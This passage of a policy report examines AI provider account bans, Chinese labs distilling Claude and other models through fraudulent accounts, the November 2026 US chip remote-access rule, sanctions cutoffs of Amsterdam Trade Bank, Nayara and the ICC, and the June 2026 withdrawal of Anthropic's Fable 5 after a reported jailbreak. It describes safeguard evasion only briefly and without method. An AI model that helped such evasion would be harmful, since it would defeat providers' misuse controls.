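The copying continued after February. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of having 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is a rise from about 640,000 exchanges a day to about 1.6 million. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises. The bans didn't stop the copying, but there might have been more of it without them.

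*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot also moved between providers, copying from Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. The report relies on a person familiar with Moonshot, and none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

Copying a model by training on its answers limits what later bans can do, because the provider can't take back what the new model has learned. If the copier publishes the new model's weights, everyone else the provider has banned gets a better substitute. Anthropic says such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

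### Bans by country and owner

Providers exclude users for where they are or who owns them, as well as for what they do. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it didn't support, including China. It had never officially offered its API there, but many Chinese developers were using it. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them discounts and help with switching, and Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. For ordinary businesses, the block mostly meant changing suppliers, and it gave OpenAI's Chinese competitors new customers.

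Cutting off access was less effective against a company set on copying. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Blocking by location also misses a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. A subsidiary that follows the rules loses access to Claude at once, and an appeal can't change who owns it. The labs that Anthropic accused five months later were already breaking its regional restrictions. An ownership rule can still be useful because it lets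 a provider close an account without proving misuse, but most of the customers it excludes have probably done nothing harmful.

The US government has since restricted the machines on which Chinese labs train their models. Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule meant to keep companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

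The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies.
- Those companies are the ones with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
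- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export law. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A lab that stayed below the threshold could therefore rent enough chips to run a model for many users, but probably not enough to train a leading one.

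Under the rule, a data centre that wants more American chips has to get a licence or drop its large Chinese customers, though the rule doesn't switch off chips already installed. Washington can therefore use its control over new chips to cause cutoffs at data centres that no American company owns.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. Another Chinese lab, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

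These estimates come from anonymous insiders, and Moonshot's is for a stricter cutoff than the rule imposes, since the rule allows smaller rentals and the government may grant licences. Z.ai was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy. Both labs are adapting. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is much smaller than GLM-5.5, and it says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

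Data centres in Asia bear some of the cost too. The Business Times reported that they were sounding out American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

### What a ban achieves when users move on

Banned users often go elsewhere, as sceptics of bans argue, but moving takes time and money. The delay helps most when defenders can use it. If a hosted model can find a new kind of flaw in widely used software, each month before criminals have an equally good model gives the software's makers another month to fix it. The delay helps much less against attacks on weaknesses that an organisation has left open for years, which is most of what the NCSC saw.

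Higher costs deter people who misuse AI for profit more than they deter states. A spam business may close if each banned account costs it more than the account earned, but an intelligence service with a budget will pay. The copying companies fall somewhere between the two. Their main advantage over American rivals has been building competitive models much more cheaply, and The Business Times reports that the new measures threaten this advantage. But a provider's other defences, such as making answers harder to learn from, may account for more of that threat than bans do.

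A provider can also get evidence from a hosted account before closing it. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek traffic to individual researchers and confirmed its suspicions of MiniMax by comparing the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. It gives other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities technical signs of copying, which may help the companies find the same people on their own services. A provider that bans a user too early may learn little, because it gets no more evidence once the user moves to an open-weight model, but waiting lets the harm continue.

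The effort people make to misuse hosted models also shows that these models offer something free ones don't. MiniMax wouldn't have sent 13 million requests through fraudulent accounts if a free model had been just as useful. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### The gap between hosted and open-weight models

A ban prevents little misuse if the banned user can download an equally capable model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mainly Chinese, are some months behind the best hosted ones, though the gap depends on the task. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discusses an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is about two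 months older, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about six weeks older. Kimi did about as well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Hosted models have improved a lot since then. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* attributes the change to progress in frontier models, the most capable ones. An attacker cut off from a model like these would lose much more than one who lost Opus 4.5 in January.

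However, most of the misusers Anthropic has described were not using its strongest models. Its September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, which involved copying, used its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are easier for open-weight models to match. This may be because the strongest models have stricter classifiers or because they are new. Either way, a typical ban in that period probably took away less capability than a comparison of the best hosted and best open-weight models would suggest.

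The November rule could make bans more effective by slowing the labs that produce the best open-weight models. If a lab releases a major model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, and that average rises to six months if it releases one every twelve months. If Moonshot's estimate is right and other labs slow down as much, open-weight models would fall about three months further behind on average. This would also hurt honest users of those models, including organisations that keep one as a fallback.

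### Who has the data

To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a ban. Providers have some of the data for this, and can estimate how many banned users return, how long they take and whether they do the same things on the new account. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish these figures by type of misuse without revealing how they recognise a returning user. They could also compare accounts that reviewers narrowly decided to ban with similar accounts that reviewers narrowly decided to keep, which would help separate the effect of the ban from differences between the users.

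However, a provider can't see what happens on other services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The law firm also reports that the use of Claude to improve phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords, fell by 8.6 per cent, and takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. But the figure would also have fallen if phishers had switched to open-weight models, which can write convincing emails too.

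Several providers could match banned users across their services, since they already share some technical signs of misuse. Privacy law limits how much they can exchange, and users banned by mistake would suffer more if other providers copied the ban. An independent body could do the matching and publish only totals. The matching would still miss people who run downloaded models, although companies that rent out the machines to run them know their own customers.

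The most important outcome is the number and severity of attacks. Victims, police forces, cyber defence agencies and the security firms that investigate break-ins hold these records. They could also record which AI model an attacker used and whether it was hosted, resold or downloaded. Investigators can sometimes learn this from a seized computer or files the attacker left behind, but often they can't. If it were recorded consistently, researchers could check whether a wave of bans at one provider reduced attacks or only moved attackers to other models.

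The effects of the November rule will be easier to see. The Bureau of Industry and Security will know how many data centres apply for licences and how many it refuses, and data centre operators know which customers they have dropped. Outsiders can also watch release dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and usually leaves six months between models, so Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. A release then would suggest that Moonshot still had enough computing power, whereas one in mid-2027 would fit the company's estimate. A delay could have other causes, as Z.ai's shows, so the date would have to be read alongside the licensing records.

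## Carrying out a sanctions order

Sanctions apply to named people, companies and institutions, unlike the November chip rule, which restricts a type of trade and which a customer can avoid by staying below its threshold. Once a government lists a customer, providers under its jurisdiction have to stop serving that customer, however harmless the use. Appealing to the provider achieves little, because the government made the decision.

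### How the law reaches a provider

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. OFAC's authority comes mostly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. According to Mondaq's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, OFAC can block a listed person's property, forbid transactions with that person and impose civil penalties under strict liability. A company can therefore be fined for a breach it knew nothing about. Criminal penalties can reach twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026).

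These rules bind American companies wherever they trade, so a US cloud company has to obey them even if the customer, the contract and the data centre are all in the Netherlands. If a foreign company helps a listed one, OFAC can list it too, and it could then lose its American software and its access to dollar payments.

A provider needs to check its customers' owners, as well as their names, against the sanctions list. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked if listed persons together own half of it or more, even if the list doesn't mention it. In an example from OFAC's guidance, two listed persons with 25 per cent each are enough. The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, B is also blocked, although the person's economic share in B is only a quarter.

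The rule counts ownership and not control, which used to give providers a clear test, but OFAC has since made it less clear. The law firm Davis Polk describes guidance on sham transactions and several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over an American trust. The listed person held less than half of the trust, but OFAC treated it as blocked because that person could direct it. A provider whose customer is 45 per cent owned by listed parties can no longer rely on the percentage alone.

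The European Union writes its sanctions lists into regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The regulations bind companies in the EU, including European subsidiaries of American companies, and cover business that others do there. An asset freeze forbids making funds or economic resources available to a listed person. This ban clearly covers a loan, but whether it covers an email subscription is debatable. National authorities decide on exemptions and penalties.

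A licence permits something that a sanction forbids. OFAC grants specific licences to individual applicants and publishes general licences, which anyone who meets the terms can use without applying. Some general licences set a wind-down period, a few weeks or months in which companies may finish their dealings with a listed customer. But a licence doesn't oblige a provider to keep serving anyone, so a cautious provider can cut the customer off on the first day of a three-month wind-down.

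### From a listing to a dead mailbox

Companies differ in the details, but a listing usually reaches the customer's screen in this order:

1. The government publishes an entry with identifying details. The entry for the International Criminal Court (ICC), for example, gives its street address in The Hague, its founding date and its Dutch VAT number.
2. The provider's screening software compares the entry with customer records. Staff look at partial matches, since many people and firms share a name.
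3. Compliance staff search for customers that the list doesn't name but that a listed person owns.
4. Lawyers read the order and any licences, and decide which services the ban covers and from what date.
5. The provider chooses how much to cut off, from a single user to every company in a group.
6. An administrator disables the sign-in. The user's password stops working, and the calendar, shared files and video calls usually go with the mailbox.
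7. The provider holds on to the stored data. US law requires companies to report blocked property to OFAC, and handing the data back may itself count as a forbidden service.

Unlike a personal user whom Anthropic bans for misuse, a listed customer may therefore lose its archive along with its service.

Over-compliance means cutting off more than the law requires for fear of penalties, and it can happen at steps two to five. Staff may treat a doubtful name match as a real one, or drop a customer because a listed person owns 40 per cent of it. Lawyers may read a vague ban broadly or ignore a wind-down period. The company may close a whole account when the order concerns only one of its users.

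Providers that fail to cut off sanctioned customers risk legal liability. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay $2,980,265.86 to settle its potential liability, and that of its Irish and Russian subsidiaries, for software and services that had reached listed persons and countries under comprehensive sanctions (OFAC, 2023). A parallel settlement with the Commerce Department brought the total to $3.3 million, according to Nixon Peabody's *Microsoft settles OFAC and BIS sanctions violations for $3.3M* (2023).

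Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer earns a provider €100,000 a year and that serving a blocked customer by mistake would cost €3 million in fines and legal fees. Keeping the customer is profitable only if the chance that it is blocked is below 100,000 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 3.3 per cent. A provider that is 95 per cent sure it may continue still does better by closing the account. This calculation leaves out the customer's loss, even if the customer is a hospital. Apart from the lost revenue, only the risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity weighs against closing the account.

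Vague wording makes the risk seem greater to providers. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of civil society groups, told Justice Info that people who work with the court ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. The Dutch government has tried to counter such fears by talking to the court's service providers about over-compliance.

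### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch lender, had financed trade between Europe and the former Soviet states since 1994. Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78 per cent of it, according to bobwessels.nl, the website of a Dutch insolvency scholar. On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States added the bank to its sanctions list. The United Kingdom also imposed sanctions. The EU had listed the bank's ultimate Russian owners but not the bank.

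Microsoft then cut off the email accounts of the bank and its staff. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Amazon, which supplied the bank's cloud services, and other technology companies gave notice that they planned similar steps. On 22 April, 16 days after the listing, an Amsterdam court put bankruptcy trustees in charge of the bank. GTR reports that people at the time described the bank as solvent and "healthy".

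Other companies besides the technology firms also withdrew from Amsterdam Trade Bank. The bank said that most of its counterparties, including correspondent banks and infrastructure providers, found it difficult to keep supporting it (quoted in GTR, *Dutch trade finance bank goes bust after Russia sanctions*). Large Dutch banks refused to carry out its payment orders, according to the Dutch central bank (cited in McLaren-Kennedy, *Russian owned Amsterdam Trade Bank declared bankrupt*, 2022). The trustees' spokesperson blamed payment problems caused by the British and American sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *Russia-Linked Amsterdam Trade Bank Declared Bankrupt*, 2022). A bank that can't move money will fail even if its email works. The loss of Microsoft and the expected loss of Amazon probably sped up the collapse and made it harder to manage, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it alone.

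Amsterdam Trade Bank had about 23,000 customers, most of them Dutch and 6,000 German. The Dutch deposit guarantee covered each customer for up to €100,000 (Sterling, 2022, *Amsterdam Trade Bank, part of Russia's Alfa Bank, declared bankrupt*).

The cutoff continued to cause damage after the bankruptcy. The trustees needed the bank's records, many of which were in Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft refused them full access because it feared US penalties (Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank's bankruptcy case*). On 3 May a Dutch court ordered Microsoft to provide access or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. One day's fine would have been more than three times what Microsoft paid OFAC a year later, so refusing access had become a larger financial risk than granting it.

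Two days after the ruling, one of the trustees said a deal on the mailboxes, spreadsheets and board minutes was almost done (Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022)). On the same day, 29 days after the listing and 13 days after the bankruptcy, OFAC issued General License 32, which gave companies until 12 July to wind down their dealings with the bank. Willkie's *OFAC issues four Russia-related general licenses, issues FAQ and amends existing FAQ* (2022) describes the licence as extending a wind-down. Companies may therefore have had some earlier permission to deal with the bank, though Microsoft still closed the mailboxes.

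### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU listed Nayara Energy in its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Nayara, an Indian company, runs a refinery at Vadinar with a capacity of 400,000 barrels a day. It has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The EU listed Nayara by name, so the sanctions did not depend on an ownership test. A test set at 50 per cent would not have covered the company, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of it.

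By 28 July Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, and staff had lost access to Outlook, Teams and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that Nayara received no advance warning and no help with a transition. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for temporary communications (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

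Nayara also asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order to restore the services. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara said Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products with fully paid-up licences. The court issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored all the services, including email and Teams, on Wednesday, shortly before the hearing, according to sources cited in PTI's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025).

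The court then closed the case, left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara called this a decision in its favour. But since the services had already been restored, the judges probably never had to decide whether European law had required the suspension.

Whether EU sanctions required the cutoff remains disputed. Nayara complained of a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the cutoff. After restoring the services, Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the European side (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). Nayara was still on the EU's sanctions list, so either the law had never required a full suspension, or Microsoft had found a lawful way to supply the company, perhaps from outside Europe.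 In either case, Microsoft could have looked for a lawful way to continue service before it cut off the mailboxes.

Microsoft's suspension disrupted Nayara's office work for some days, but there is no good evidence that it interrupted any fuel supplies. The listing had other effects, including a cut in output at Vadinar, which Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

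### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't a member and rejects the court's claim that it can try nationals of non-member states for crimes committed on members' territory. In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with Executive Order 14203, which led to sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gave him "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

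On 15 May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Banks in Britain had also blocked his accounts. Microsoft didn't respond to the agency's request for comment.

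Everyone agrees that Khan lost the mailbox and that the sanctions were the reason. The disagreement is about who closed it:

- In June 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).
- In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".
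- On 10 February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision and Microsoft had not. When an MP objected that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, and that Khan lost access as a result, Milward replied "We did", and added that the court can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).
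- Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

Smith's denial is about the court and the Associated Press report is about one man, so they can both be true. Microsoft nearly concedes the report's main point in its Danish statement. Most likely, Microsoft told the court it could not keep serving Khan, and someone at one of the two organisations then disabled his account. Which organisation did so affects who is to blame, but it made little difference to Khan.

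The court at least had months of contact with its provider, which Nayara and the Dutch bank seem not to have had. It also kept its other mailboxes, though Khan's apparently stayed closed.

Other people's caution did more harm to the court. Two American human rights organisations stopped working with it, and staff at one no longer answered its emails. The order targeted the court's work on Israel, but it disrupted a case about Sudan. A lawyer for Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court who was suing the Trump administration over the sanctions, said that the investigation of atrocities there had ground to a halt. That claim comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it concerns Iverson's fear of prosecution rather than lost software. Early in 2026 Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's office in the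 first months but were not stopping investigations.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials, and US companies had to avoid serving them while still serving their colleagues. The court began copying its evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with European software.

### The whole court on the list

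On 9 October 2026 the United States added the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself to its sanctions list. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, as quoted in Marc Weller's *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). American companies and citizens must block any property of the court that they hold and report it to OFAC, subject to licences and exceptions, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the blog Mr. Sanctions, which reproduces the official notice.

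The campaign group DAWN (2026), which is suing the administration over the sanctions, adds that the listing bars US companies and banks from any transaction with the court that OFAC hasn't licensed. Without a licence, Microsoft would therefore have to cut off the whole court, not just one mailbox. Two other American suppliers would also have to cut it off. They provide the software that the prosecutor's office uses to store and analyse evidence: RelativityOne, from a Chicago company under a five-year, $2.5 million contract that the court signed in 2022, and eVault, from a Boston company.

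OFAC published four general licences with the listing, and Mr. Sanctions gives their titles. Number 13 covers "certain transactions" with the court, number 14 telecommunications and enterprise software, number 15 pensions and number 16 some of the court's detainees. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relayed the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*'s findings on the software licence. The licence has no end date and lets American IT companies continue to supply, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court, and handle the related payments through the court's blocked bank accounts. A State Department spokesperson told *de Volkskrant* that sanctions often include exemptions when these serve US economic and security interests.

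The court also has some time before the sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). That date is exactly 180 days after the listing, which suggests that one of the licences, probably number 13, provides a wind-down period. The court's 125 member states met from 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften the measures. They were working on a proposal for talks with Washington, but diplomats expected no agreement on reforms to meet US objections.

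As of early December 2026, therefore, US law doesn't force American software companies to stop serving the court. The general licence has no end date, but OFAC can amend or revoke it at any time. Its wording may also not cover everything the court uses. For example, the prosecutor's office sorts incoming evidence with AI, and a provider's lawyers would have to decide whether a hosted AI model counts as enterprise software. It is also unclear whether suppliers will use the permission.

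Some of the court's suppliers had already left. On 21 September 2026, before the court was on the list, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court. As a Dutch company, ProcoliX had no general duty to obey US sanctions, and in September the sanctions covered only individual court officials. Fear of further sanctions seems the most likely reason it left, which makes this the clearest case of over-compliance among the suppliers. Three days later, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court. That report needs confirming, because it fits poorly with OFAC's effort two weeks later to let American software companies keep supplying the court.

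The court may find it harder to keep its banks than its software companies. DAWN warned that European banks were moving closer to abandoning the court and urged the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it names. That would give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep serving the court, though the bank would still risk losing its American business.

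### What the law required, and what time would have changed

| Cutoff | Did the law require it? | Who lost most | What a licence or more time could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Yes, under US law, unless a wind-down licence already applied | Depositors, staff and trustees | Kept email and records open for an orderly closure |
| Nayara, 2025 | Doubtful, under EU law | Nayara's office staff | Allowed the company to copy its data and move its mail |
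| Khan's mailbox, 2025 | Probably, under US law, for Khan alone | Khan and people who wrote to him | Kept the mailbox open, if the licence covered listed officials |
| ProcoliX and the court, 2026 | No | The court | Little, because the law didn't require the cutoff |

The people who lost most were seldom the ones the government wanted to influence. The sanctions on Amsterdam Trade Bank were aimed at Russia, but savers in the Netherlands and Germany had to claim their money from a guarantee fund. Rosneft kept its stake in Nayara while office workers in India lost their email. Khan was the target, although the order also slowed the work of colleagues who had nothing to do with the Israeli case.

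Extra time would have helped the Dutch bank's customers more than its owners. Its payment partners had also left, so a software licence alone would probably not have saved it. But if OFAC had issued a clear licence on the day of the listing, staff could have kept working while they closed accounts or looked for a buyer, and the trustees would not have needed a court order to read the bank's email. Sixteen days is too short to move a bank to new systems, but the 180 days the court received might be enough to move at least the most important ones.

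Nayara needed much less time. A week's warning would have let it copy its files and set up mail accounts elsewhere, instead of hurriedly setting them up with Rediff. The lawsuit was a fairly effective remedy for an outage that lasted only days, and it worked before any judge had ruled on the merits. The threat of a fine had a similar effect in the Dutch case. Both customers could go to a court in their own country that had authority over Microsoft, which does business in India and the Netherlands. The ICC can't easily do the same, because an order to serve Khan would have required Microsoft to break US law.

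A dangerous customer, such as an arms dealer or a ransomware gang, could use the same six-month wind-down to move money and erase records, so a government might want an immediate freeze. But a narrower licence could let a customer read and export its data while forbidding new payments, or keep email running while lawyers settle the rest. OFAC's four licences for the court show that a government can write such exceptions on the same day as the listing. The bank, however, got its dedicated licence only after it had failed.

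## Carrying out an order against one AI model

The US order of 12 June 2026 named two products, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whereas a sanctions order names a customer. Anthropic switched both off in less than five hours.

### From release to return

Mythos models are Anthropic's strongest at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company launched the first one in April through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let companies repair their own systems before criminals had similar tools. It initially gave access only to twelve American technology and financial firms, and later added about 40 more US software companies. In June it released a new model to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to the public, with much stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.

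Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already handling the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

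| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for every customer |
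| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The return dates in the table come from Anthropic's own posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, also reports that access returned from 1 July. Some online accounts give 18 June, but both models were still offline that evening, when Herrera and Nolan published their article. The public therefore had Fable 5 for less than four days before losing it for more than eighteen.

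### The licence requirement

The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could supply the models to any foreign national, which is not formally a ban. Under US export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters covered sales to particular buyers in China, whereas the June letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

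The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a German engineer in San Francisco, the law treats the release as an export to Germany. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, but people on temporary work visas do, as did many of Anthropic's own staff. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's online portal, that it would face criminal and civil penalties for a breach, and that the requirement would last until the bureau changed or withdrew it.

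Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited two legal provisions that don't fit the order well. One lets the bureau control exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals without explaining which military-intelligence use he had in mind. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

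The Harvard essay argues that using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, and never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself release it. Export rules also exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. The government's best reply is that foreign labs can copy a model by training on its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. But that is also a laborious reconstruction, so the rule on compiled programs counts against this reply.

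Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is kinder to the government and calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible". He separates three things that Commerce might control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology if they are necessary for building hacking tools that the rules already cover.
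- **Any use of the running model.** Export law hasn't traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend it that far, which suggests that members thought existing law fell short.

The directive took the broadest of these forms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court much less reason to decide the question.

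### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't use its records to tell them apart from foreigners. A payment card issued in Ohio may belong to a Korean student, and a connection from Paris may come from an American on holiday. When another company builds an app on the model, Anthropic may know nothing about the app's users.

Even a good check for foreign users would have missed some, and Anthropic could have been prosecuted for serving them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 70 million foreign users and its check correctly identifies 99 per cent of them. It would still let 700,000 through. The order took effect on a Friday evening, so there was no time to build any check.

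The identity checks Anthropic introduced in April couldn't have covered everyone overnight, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. A passport check for paying customers looks more feasible over eighteen days. It is unclear whether Anthropic considered one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

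The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. The June case only partly supports this. Anthropic easily shut off a hosted model in an evening, but it couldn't shut it off for some people while keeping it available to others.

### Two accounts of the danger

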